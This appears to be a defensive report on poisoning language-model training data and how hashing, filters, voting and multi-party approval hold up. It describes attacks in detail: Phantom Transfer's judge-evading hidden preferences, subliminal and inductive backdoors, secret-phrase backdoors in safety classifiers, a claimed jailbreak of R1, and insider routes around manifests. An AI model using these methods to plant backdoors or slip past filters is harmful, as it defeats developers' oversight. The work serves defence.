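The file that a curator hashes may not be what the model reads. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) shows how to make PDFs that display one text to a person and give another to the program that extracts text for a language model. Such a file can pass human review and match its hash every time. The mismatch also occurs without an attacker. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets of apps converted to images for malware detection. In one dataset, every app had a different file hash, yet 15.6% of the images were duplicates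 because different app files can contain identical code. Developers therefore need hashes of the processed data as well as the original files.

An example with four sound recordings shows how a small change alters the root. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so the example uses toy formulas. Each recording has a number, a label (1 for car, 2 for truck) and a made-up file fingerprint. Its hash is the remainder when 10 × number + 7 × label + fingerprint is divided by 97. Two hashes combine into the remainder when 3 × the first + 5 × the second is divided by 97.

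| | Original | Recording 3 relabelled as a car |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 1: car, fingerprint 42 | 59 | 59 |
| Recording 2: truck, fingerprint 17 | 51 | 51 |
| Recording 3: truck, fingerprint 63 | 10 | **3** |
| Recording 4: car, fingerprint 88 | 38 | 38 |
| Recordings 1 and 2 combined | 44 | 44 |
| Recordings 3 and 4 combined | 26 | **5** |
| Root | 68 | **60** |

The curator signed a root of 68, but the training job computes 60, so the job stops. Unlike SHA-256, the toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing recording 3's fingerprint from 63 to 70 would bring the root back to 68.

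Dahme ran a larger version of this attack on about 9,600 recordings of traffic. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the data, made the trained model mistake 95.7% of new truck recordings for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. The attack altered about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The exact figures are uncertain, because the largest dose supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, more than the training set seems to have held. Still, a manifest covering the labels would have exposed even a single changed label.

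### What the check throws away

An exact hash also rejects harmless changes. If a website recompresses, crops or enlarges a photograph, the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same URLs in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the images that were still available. Web pages probably have the same problem, because a new menu or a changed date alters the page's hash even if the article stays the same. Hashing only the extracted text would avoid some of these losses.

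A perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar fingerprints, would keep more images than a cryptographic hash. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues do not consider them a real defence, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

Adoption has been patchy, partly because checking hashes can reduce a model's accuracy. After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten original datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. Hashes also protect only the users who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most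 popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. These figures come from the paper's 2024 version, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. The US agencies behind *AI Data Security* now advise data users to verify hashes of raw data, according to a summary by the trade publication Periop Leader (2025).

Trainers who download images again lose many of them even without a hash check. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a new crawl of DataComp, a large list of captioned images, in which 76.1% of the addresses tried still worked and 39.6% gave a usable image. Most of the losses among working addresses came from a minimum image size. The lost images aren't quite a random sample. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images from DataComp's main collection that no longer downloaded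 with 1,000 that did. The missing ones were slightly larger on average, contained more faces and scored higher on DataComp's measure of quality. A hash check could add its own skew, for example by excluding images from websites that recompress their pictures.

Developers can avoid most of this by keeping a copy of the data they reviewed. Changes on the web cannot make a stored copy fail its hash check, so developers mainly need storage and a new manifest after each processing step. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose maintainers host every picture themselves, so trainers download the same pictures the curators saw. The maintainers can do this because the pictures are in the public domain. A private company can keep its own copy even where it could not legally publish one, although copyright may limit that too.

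### Poison that was already there

A hash can show whether a file has changed since someone computed it, but it cannot detect poison that was already there. The claimed poisoning of DeepSeek R1 would be an example, if it happened. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a prompt mentioning Pliny's work on bypassing safeguards made R1 ignore its restrictions. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the behaviour from Pliny's public GitHub repository, which held prompts for bypassing the safeguards of more than 25 models. They treated the prompt's success as confirmation and did not inspect any training data, so their evidence is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne's description of a successful backdoor suggests.

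There are other explanations. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that R1's safeguards were also weak in tests that did not depend on planted web text, so a prompt asking R1 to drop them might have worked anyway. Pliny made a similar claim about another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, but that model found the planted text through its search tool. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classified that as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering. To settle the R1 case, someone would have to find the repository in the training data and, ideally, train a comparable model without it. Outsiders can't do this, because DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its data.

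If the repository was in R1's training data, a manifest would not have kept it out. Pliny published the text openly, the crawler would have copied it exactly, and every later hash would have matched. A manifest would have helped afterwards by showing which versions of the data contained the repository.

Propaganda in web archives is better documented. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A developer who hashed and pinned the later archive would have preserved all of them. Archived text does not always end up in a model, though. DFRLab got an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, to reproduce almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived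 at least 17 times. It could not get the same model to reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may not have memorised them. Developers need filters to remove harmful text, because a hash only shows whether the data has changed.

### What each attacker can still do

Mandatory hashes defeat an outsider who buys lapsed domains, because the trainer discards any altered image and loses only that training example. Hashes do not stop an outsider who posts text before the crawl, which the experiments with poisoned comments suggest is the easier route for language models. A delayed or randomised snapshot makes brief edits less likely to get through, but does little about text that stays up for months because nobody objects to it.

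An insider who can edit stored files but cannot sign manifests has to make changes before the manifest is signed, because a later edit would fail the hash check and could stop the next training job. Hashing does not stop someone who is allowed to sign new manifests. They could add 250 documents, recompute the root and sign it, and every check would pass. Carlini and colleagues do not cover this case, since their defence assumes honest maintainers and an untampered list. They recommend public logs partly so that a compromised maintainer cannot quietly give different lists to different users. Inside a company, a log would at least show that the root changed a week before a training run. Preventing the change requires a rule about who may approve a manifest, such as multi-party authorisation.

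An engineer might also get around the manifest by changing the data loader so that it skips the check, or by altering the configuration so that an approved dataset counts ten times as much. Hashing the code and configuration along with the data blocks the configuration change, but anyone who controls the machine that does the checking can still skip the check. Proving afterwards that the approved data produced the weights is a separate problem.

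A state-level attacker can recruit the person who signs, steal the signing key or break into the machine that verifies the data. The team can detect a stolen key from the log only if someone regularly compares its entries with the team's intended releases. A state can also bypass the company by publishing text in bulk, as the Pravda network does, and waiting for crawlers to collect it.

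## Can filters find poisoned samples?

A hash cannot detect text that was poisoned before it arrived, so developers also need filters that examine the content. Every filter assumes that poisoned text differs from ordinary text in some particular way. For example, it may read badly, repeat itself, stand out in a model's internal representations, or look wrong to an attentive reader.

### What ordinary cleaning catches

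Developers already clean data before pre-training, but this cleaning mostly measures form. They use rules against pages with too many symbols or too few words, and quality scores that often come from a small trained model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on the output of Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds AI crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three annotators read 322 of its documents and found a made-up fact, broken logic or a similar defect in 68.0%. A public pipeline for cleaning source code still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub.

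One pipeline kept 50.8% of the poisoned text, another 13.0% and the strictest 0.1%. The strictest also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, which Poison Fountain's text imitates. Most of the rejections came from one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. None of the pipelines removed the poisoned text for being wrong.

A perplexity check relies on poison being hard to predict. It has a fair chance of catching documents that teach a model to print gibberish, since these contain gibberish. But Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for ordinary cleaned web text, so the check would have rated the poison as higher quality.

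Duplicate removal works when an attacker reuses text. Zhang and colleagues found only 55 distinct documents among 179 archived pages from a homemade crawler trap. Poison Fountain, by contrast, writes a new document for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not reduce the number of poisoned comments that survived. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

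### Outliers and judges

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned samples using a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers a neural network computes from each input before it produces an answer. The spectral signatures method takes all the training examples with the same label, computes their average representation μ, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each example with representation r gets the score (v · (r − μ))², and the developer discards the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering uses the representations to split the examples for a label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect.

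Both methods assume that poisoned examples are a minority and that the trigger changes their representations in a strong, shared way. The methods suited image classifiers, which sort pictures under fixed labels. A chatbot's training examples have no such labels, so the developer must group them some other way.

A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether it looks poisoned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that this works against an older kind of attack. Their judge had no information about the attack but flagged every example containing a planted trigger word. It also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

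### The arithmetic of a 99.9% filter

Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data, as in the simple backdoor experiments. If a filter catches a fraction t of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250 / (1 − t) of them. Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 5 trillion weights, assuming 1,150 tokens per document.

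| Poison the filter catches | Documents to plant | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.29 million | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 288 million | 0.00029% |

Even with the best filter in the table, the attacker needs less than three millionths of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate. But an outsider must also get each document past the other obstacles. At the rate Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, adding the 99.9% filter to ordinary cleaning raises the number of pages the outsider must comment on from about 190,000 to about 190 million, if the filter and the cleaning act independently.

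The 99.9% figure is fragile because it is an average over the poison the developer has tested. An attacker who can run the filter, or a good copy of it, can discard every document it catches and plant only those that pass, so they again need only 250 documents.

Filters also reject good text. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, a filter that wrongly rejects 0.1% of good text discards about 100 billion tokens, as much as Hu and colleagues used to train each of their models. This is still a small loss compared with ordinary cleaning: *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one common set of filters leaves only 13% of the tokens. At 0.1%, Banerjee and Aarne therefore seem too pessimistic in warning that even fairly good filters will hurt a model's capabilities, unless the mistakes fall mostly on one subject, such as computer security. A filter that wrongly rejected 7.8% of good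 text, as the judge did, would discard 7.8 trillion tokens.

False alarms also make it hard to tell that an attack is under way. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents and the filter flags all of them along with 87 million good ones, about one flagged document in 350 is poisoned, and there are too many to check by hand.

### Training on another model's numbers

The filters described so far work only if the text contains something to detect. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used a system prompt (a standing instruction that users do not normally see) to tell a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal. The teacher then continued lists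 of three-digit numbers, and a filter discarded any reply containing anything but numbers and separators. The researchers trained a "student" copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one of the stronger settings, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. The rate fell to 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt used in training, and to 19.9% when the test used a different one. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They consider the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel.

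One argument for taking the effect more seriously is Cloud and colleagues' proof that one sufficiently small training step on any of a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. The theorem does not establish how much the student's behaviour changes. They also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, through a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Both the theorem and the early experiments require the teacher and student to come from the same base model.

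Clean data can make this kind of poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names.

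Their explanation is that training can attribute the German to either the name or the number task, because the two always occur together in the poisoned lists. Training also tends to keep changes to the weights small, which in their model favours attributing the German to the task. Ordinary conversation has no number task, so the German doesn't appear there. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, so training attributes the German to the name, which can appear in any conversation.

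This undermines the natural safety check of training a small model on a suspect batch to see whether it misbehaves, because the batch may look harmless until the developer mixes it with the rest of the data. But the effect needed a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data is an unreliable defence. It proposes a modified training method that reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of the intended learning. Banerjee and Aarne advise extra scrutiny for data from the model in training or its relatives, and their proposed records of which model wrote each text would help identify it. They knew of no technique for detecting a subliminal trait.

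*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the direction in which a hidden trait shifts a model's weights. The developer has a suspect teacher write datasets for several tasks and fine-tunes the same base model on each separately. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning useful skills should vary with the task. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by how much the change in that direction varies between datasets. The estimated trait direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and the matrix S records the variation.

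Suppose three datasets move the student 1.04, 0.95 and 1.01 units towards a trait, and 1, 2 and 6 units towards better coding. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 3 for coding, so averages alone point mostly to coding. Dividing each average by the variance across datasets gives about 714 for the trait and 0.64 for coding. This method recovered animal preferences without being told what to look for, and removing them barely reduced performance on the tasks. But it always returns some direction, so a person has to amplify that direction in the model and judge whether the result is a trait or only a skill. It also fails if the trait varies as much as the skills do.

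### Poison made of true statements

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that are individually accurate and harmless. A model trained on facts about Adolf Hitler took on a Hitler persona. GPT-4.1, trained to name birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book, began to write like someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in openly available models. Clarke and colleagues strengthened it by diluting the old names with current ones. A small open model trained on 600 old names alone answered in the old style at most 10.0% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name. Adding 20,000 current bird names to the training data raised the rate to 71.9%.

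Betley and colleagues also described inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour needs to appear in the data, because the model generalises to both. In a harmless example, a dataset might contain 1920s-style answers to prompts dated 1920 and 1950s-style answers to prompts dated 1950. The model could then infer the style for a prompt dated 1935, even though a search of the data for that date would find nothing.

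Banerjee and Aarne list inductive backdoors among the attacks that no known technique detects. Draganov and colleagues got more encouraging results when they gave a judge a description of the attack and tested the judge on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, the Hitler facts and a set about Israeli dishes. The judge caught every poisoned example in both and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones. A check for unusual word frequencies caught all of the Hitler examples and none of the dish examples. But a real defender would have to guess which attack to describe to the judge.

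### When the judge knows the attack

Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer to survive even a fully informed judge. They told a teacher model to admire a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. The model then answered about 52,000 everyday requests from a public dataset. The researchers deleted every reply that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, then deleted any in which a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, detected the slightest favour towards it. The remaining replies looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

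They then fine-tuned other models on the data and asked each one to name its favourite thing of a given kind, using 50 versions of the question. Unlike subliminal learning, this method did not require the teacher and student to share a base model. Data from Google's Gemma 3 worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after three treatments of the data. The informed judge received the target, the method, the name of the teacher model and sample replies. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

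| Target | Poison the informed judge removed | GPT-4.1 names the target: random 10% removed | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The test was somewhat biased against the judge, GPT-5.1-mini. The team had already used the same model to remove everything it could recognise while preparing the attack, so it was unlikely to find much on a second pass. This setup is realistic for an attacker who can practise against the developer's filter, but is less informative about one who cannot.

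Other defences failed too, so the repeated judge is not the whole explanation. After filtering with spectral signatures, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini named the targets at least as often as it did after random removal, and activation clustering lowered the rates only slightly. The team also trained a classifier on real poisoned samples for all four targets. It chose correctly among five categories about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack, but the rates were still 56% for Reagan, 36% for the United Kingdom and 34% for Catholicism.

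The Phantom Transfer attack has demanding conditions. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, except in tests that varied the mixture. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in clean data therefore weakens the basic attack, unlike in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with a trigger. Phantom Transfer's own version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. The attack also worked better on open-ended requests, such as writing a story, than on requests with only a few reasonable answers. It instilled a preference, which is much less than a strategy for advancing someone's interests. No tested filter stopped it reliably, and Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the finished model as well as filtering the data.

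### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

A developer who has seen a model misbehave can search the training data for the cause, which is called data attribution. Banerjee and Aarne think this is more tractable than looking for every kind of poison in advance. Each training example pushes the weights in a particular direction, called its gradient. In one simple approach, the developer computes the gradient that would make the bad answer more likely and compares it with each training example's gradient. Examples that push the weights in a similar direction get high scores, and a person reads those first.

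Comparing full gradients across trillions of tokens takes a great deal of computation because each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so developers have to work with compressed gradients or a shortlist of data. The method also cannot start until someone sees the behaviour, so it misses a well-hidden backdoor. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the same poisoned examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, so scoring each example on its own may miss the effect of the combination. Banerjee and Aarne list reliable retrieval of poisoned examples as an open problem.

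### A guarantee from voting

Certified methods limit how much damage a given number of poisoned documents can do, without trying to recognise the poison. The developer uses a hash to assign each document to one of k separate parts, so that adding a document does not move any of the others. It then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every answer.

Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂. A planted document lands in one part and can change only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. So r planted documents cannot change the result as long as

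r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for an answer, 199 planted documents cannot change the result, however the attacker writes them. The guarantee also covers poison that nobody can recognise, including Phantom Transfer, if the attacker plants few enough documents.

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires the top answer to lead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. If the developer divides 100 trillion tokens among them, each gets about 200 billion. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 10 billion weights, while the whole corpus would support one with 5 trillion. The developer must then run 501 small models for every answer and loses the main benefit of a large one. Voting also suits questions with a short list of possible answers, because two models rarely write the same paragraph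 and free text therefore produces few clear majorities.

The models must not share anything that an attacker may have poisoned. If all 501 start from the same pre-trained model, poisoned data used to train it can affect every vote, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. Researchers are still refining the approach, for example in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). For now, the approach suits small classifiers much better than large language models.

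### Poisoning the filter

Many filters are trained models themselves, so an attacker can poison their training data too. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) tested this on classifiers that block dangerous requests to a chatbot, which developers fine-tune on labelled examples much as they do data filters. Bowers, Ali and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests related to biological harm on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples labelled as harmless, each containing a secret phrase. With 32 of these, including the phrase in a harmful request got it past the classifier almost every time, at all three training set sizes.

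The team repeated the experiment once per setting with data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let 67 of 100 test requests through, and with 128 it let through all 100. Planting the secret phrase sometimes weakened a classifier against other attacks, which might alert testers, but under some conditions the loss was small enough that testers would probably not notice. These tests used fixed sets of attacks, and testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more. The team suggests that companies restrict access to the classifier's training data.

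The small size of these datasets also helps the defender. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poisoned examples in the classifier's training data, an attacker would have to plant 32,000 to get 32 through, nearly as many examples as the largest training set contained. A team could also have several people or models read all 33,000 examples in that set. Voting is less practical, even with datasets this small. A guarantee against 32 poisoned examples needs at least 65 classifiers, each trained on about 500 examples, which is probably too few for good performance.

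Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers plant known poison, called canary samples, and check that the filter catches it. A test with too few canaries can overlook a weakened filter. If someone secretly degrades a filter from 99.9% to 99%, a test with 100 canaries has about a 37% chance of showing no misses. With 1,000 canaries, the degraded filter should miss about ten and the sound one about one. Canaries would not expose a filter backdoor like the one Bowers and colleagues built, because the filter still catches everything that lacks the secret phrase.

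They also propose dividing the work, so that one team builds the spam filter, another looks for hidden signals, and no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and gives a lot of power to the few people who see everything.

It is unclear how much it helps to keep filters secret. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes contests to find out. A "blue team" builds reasonable data filters and tests for the finished model, then freezes them. A "red team" tries to plant a dangerous hidden behaviour. If it fails, it gets more advantages, such as more poisoned data, chances to practise against the frozen filters, or access to the model's weights midway through training. Once it succeeds, it freezes its method and the blue team looks for a defence. If the blue team cannot find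 one, the organisers add security measures, such as keeping the filters secret, until the blue team wins.

A note from Forethought, a research organisation, describes three settings. In Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping its models, audits the finished model and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B leaves out the record, and Plan C has only the audit. Under Plan C, swapping the model is easier than poisoning the data. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were at Plan C. It would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. The note is a proposal with no results, and Forethought presents it as rough.

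### How much filters hinder each attacker

Filters work best against outsiders who have no copy of them. These attackers can still write fluent falsehoods that pass ordinary cleaning, but a separate, secret poison filter could force them to post on thousands of times as many pages. Published filters protect much less. Outsiders mostly can't carry out the hidden-signal attacks through web comments, because those attacks require a large share of a fine-tuning dataset. An outsider might get that share by publishing a useful synthetic dataset that developers then adopt. Developers can reduce this risk by refusing synthetic data whose source they cannot check.

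Filters alone would probably fail against insiders. An insider who prepares fine-tuning data can give the teacher model a hidden instruction, and results with Phantom Transfer suggest that reading the teacher's output would not reveal that instruction. An insider who works on the filter can study it or mislabel a few dozen of its training examples. Complete records of how each dataset was made, and a second team that controls the filter and its data, would make both attacks riskier.

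A state-level attacker can combine these routes by recruiting someone at a company that supplies training data, building its own copies of the filters from stolen code, and paying for the millions of posts that an ordinary outsider could not manage. Against a state, filters mainly make an attack more expensive and give later investigators material to compare.

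## Does requiring several people to approve a training run stop an insider?

Anyone authorised to sign a data manifest can sign one for poisoned data, and anyone who maintains a filter can weaken it. Organisations usually deal with this by dividing that power among several people.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody holds all the permissions needed to complete it. For example, one engineer can prepare fine-tuning data but cannot start a training run, while another can start runs but cannot edit data. Multi-party authorisation is a rule, enforced by the system, that nobody can make a given change alone. A company needs both, because engineers whose changes don't need approval can still do damage within their own part of the work, and if duties aren't separated, whoever administers the approval system can switch it off.

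### How an approval works

The proposer submits one exact version of a change, and the system records its content hash. The system selects one or more approvers other than the proposer. Each approver examines that version and signs its hash with a private key. Before a training job starts, the scheduler (the program that assigns computers to jobs) recomputes the hash and checks that enough different people have signed it. If the proposer edits anything after approval, the signatures no longer count.

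The scheduler's check enforces the approval requirement, whereas a written policy that engineers should get a second opinion would restrain only those who chose to follow it.

The system also writes every proposal, approval, rejection and override to an append-only log on machines that neither proposers nor approvers control. When a company deploys a new model, Banerjee and Aarne want the log to record who approved it, what tests the company ran and how the company intends the model to behave. An investigator can later compare the stated intention with what the model does.

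Changes to the approval system need approval too, because an insider who can add a friend to the list of approvers, or edit the scheduler's code, can get a tampered run started without deceiving anyone.

### Seven approvals for one run

A fine-tuning run has at least seven inputs or decisions that one dishonest person could use to change the result.

| What needs approval | What one person could do with it | What an approver can check |
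|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Add poisoned examples | Sources, the scripts that made the data, a random sample |
| Filter version | Let poison through | The code change, and results on planted poison |
| Code commit | Skip a hash check or load extra data | Every changed line |
| Configuration | Multiply one dataset's influence | Every setting, beside those of the previous run |
| Reward or grading rules | Reinforce the wrong answers | The rules, and the scores they give to sample answers |
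| Model specification (the description of how the model should behave) | Redefine what counts as a good answer | The text, beside the previous version |
| Checkpoint promotion (moving a set of weights towards release) | Swap in other weights | Test results, and whether the hash matches the run's output |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation for changes to datasets, updates to filters and the deployment of new models. The other items in the table are there because an insider who cannot change the data could get a similar result by changing the reward or the configuration.

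Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on 40,000 examples of tax advice. Priya proposes the manifest, and the system picks Tom, from another team, to review it. Once Priya can no longer edit the set, the system draws 500 examples at random and shows them to Tom. He also reads the script that produced the data. The filter, code and specification have not changed since the last approved run, so their old approvals still apply. Lena proposes a configuration that gives the tax data a weight of 1 in the training mix, and a new grading rule that rewards answers for citing the relevant law. Two other engineers approve them.

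Before the job starts, Lena changes the weight from 1 to 10. The configuration's hash no longer matches the approved one, so the scheduler rejects the job and the log records the attempt. She restores the old value and the run goes ahead. When it finishes, the training system records the hash of the new checkpoint. A test team evaluates that file, and two people who had no part in the run approve its promotion. The company's servers load only weights with the approved hash, which prevents anyone from swapping the file later, as long as nobody has tampered with the servers.

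If Priya had poisoned the examples before she proposed them, though, the only obstacle would have been Tom's reading.

### When one person was enough

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks in a research project, in Futurism's translation of its statement. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern belonged to an advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its large models or its commercial products.

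The size of the damage is disputed. One headline put it at $10 million (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance said online reports of 8,000 affected graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). The company then sued the former intern, a doctoral student, for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China (Insurance Journal, 2024). The company alleges that the intern tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The intern has repeatedly denied it.

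If ByteDance's account is right, an intern with an ordinary grievance interfered with a training project over two months. Such sabotage wastes computing time and tends to get noticed. The published accounts don't explain what access the intern had, so it is unclear which approval would have stopped the intern.

The two xAI cases are more informative about review. In February 2025 Grok, the company's chatbot, briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed Grok's system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users found the change because xAI lets them read the prompt, and the company reversed it.

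On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. This time the company had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it, according to an xAI passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not name the employee or explain how they did it. It promised round-the-clock monitoring, according to WSVN, and further checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as quoted by Newsday, which implies that an employee could do so until then.

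Neither change altered Grok's weights, and both were conspicuous enough for the public to notice. A careful attacker could do more with the same access. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. One person's edit to the prompt would then activate the hidden behaviour for every user, so a company should require several people to approve changes to the prompt as well as the weights.

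An insider case from October 2026 concerns spying, but it bears on who might recruit staff at an AI company. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee. Wheatley's *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The accused engineer had worked on a product team since July 2025. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

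Prosecutors allege a link to the Saudi government. They allege that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026) and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and son left the United States (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). Nobody has accused the engineer of tampering with a model, and approval rules for training would not have stopped anyone from hiding a microphone. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want tighter limits on what employees can access.

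### What an approver can actually read

An approver can read all of a 200-line code change in about an hour, though they may still miss something, as Lasse Collin apparently did with a one-character error in xz.

An approver who reads only a sample of a large training dataset can easily miss poisoned examples. Suppose an insider hides 250 poisoned examples among a million, and an approver reads 500 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains any poisoned examples is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^500, or about 12%. For a 95% chance, the approver would have to read about 12,000 examples, which takes 200 hours at a minute each. The same number of poisoned examples is easier to find in a smaller dataset. If 250 of Priya's 40,000 examples were poisoned, Tom's sample of 500 would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one.

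Tom also has to recognise the poison. If it were like Phantom Transfer's, which got past even a judge that had been given a description of the method, he could read all 40,000 answers and reasonably approve them.

It therefore helps to require approval earlier, when someone creates the data. For example, an approver who read the instructions for Phantom Transfer's teacher model could hardly miss the order to admire a particular target. A company can require data-generating jobs to use only approved scripts and prompts, and allow only files from those jobs into the manifest. An insider attempting this attack would then have to disguise the instruction or get data in from outside.

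Purchased data is harder to cover because the buyer doesn't control how the supplier made it. Banerjee and Aarne advise extra scrutiny for it. They think suppliers could eventually offer records of who handled the data at each stage, but say the methods for this need more research.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Two dishonest people can defeat a rule that requires two people. How likely this is depends mostly on who picks the second one.

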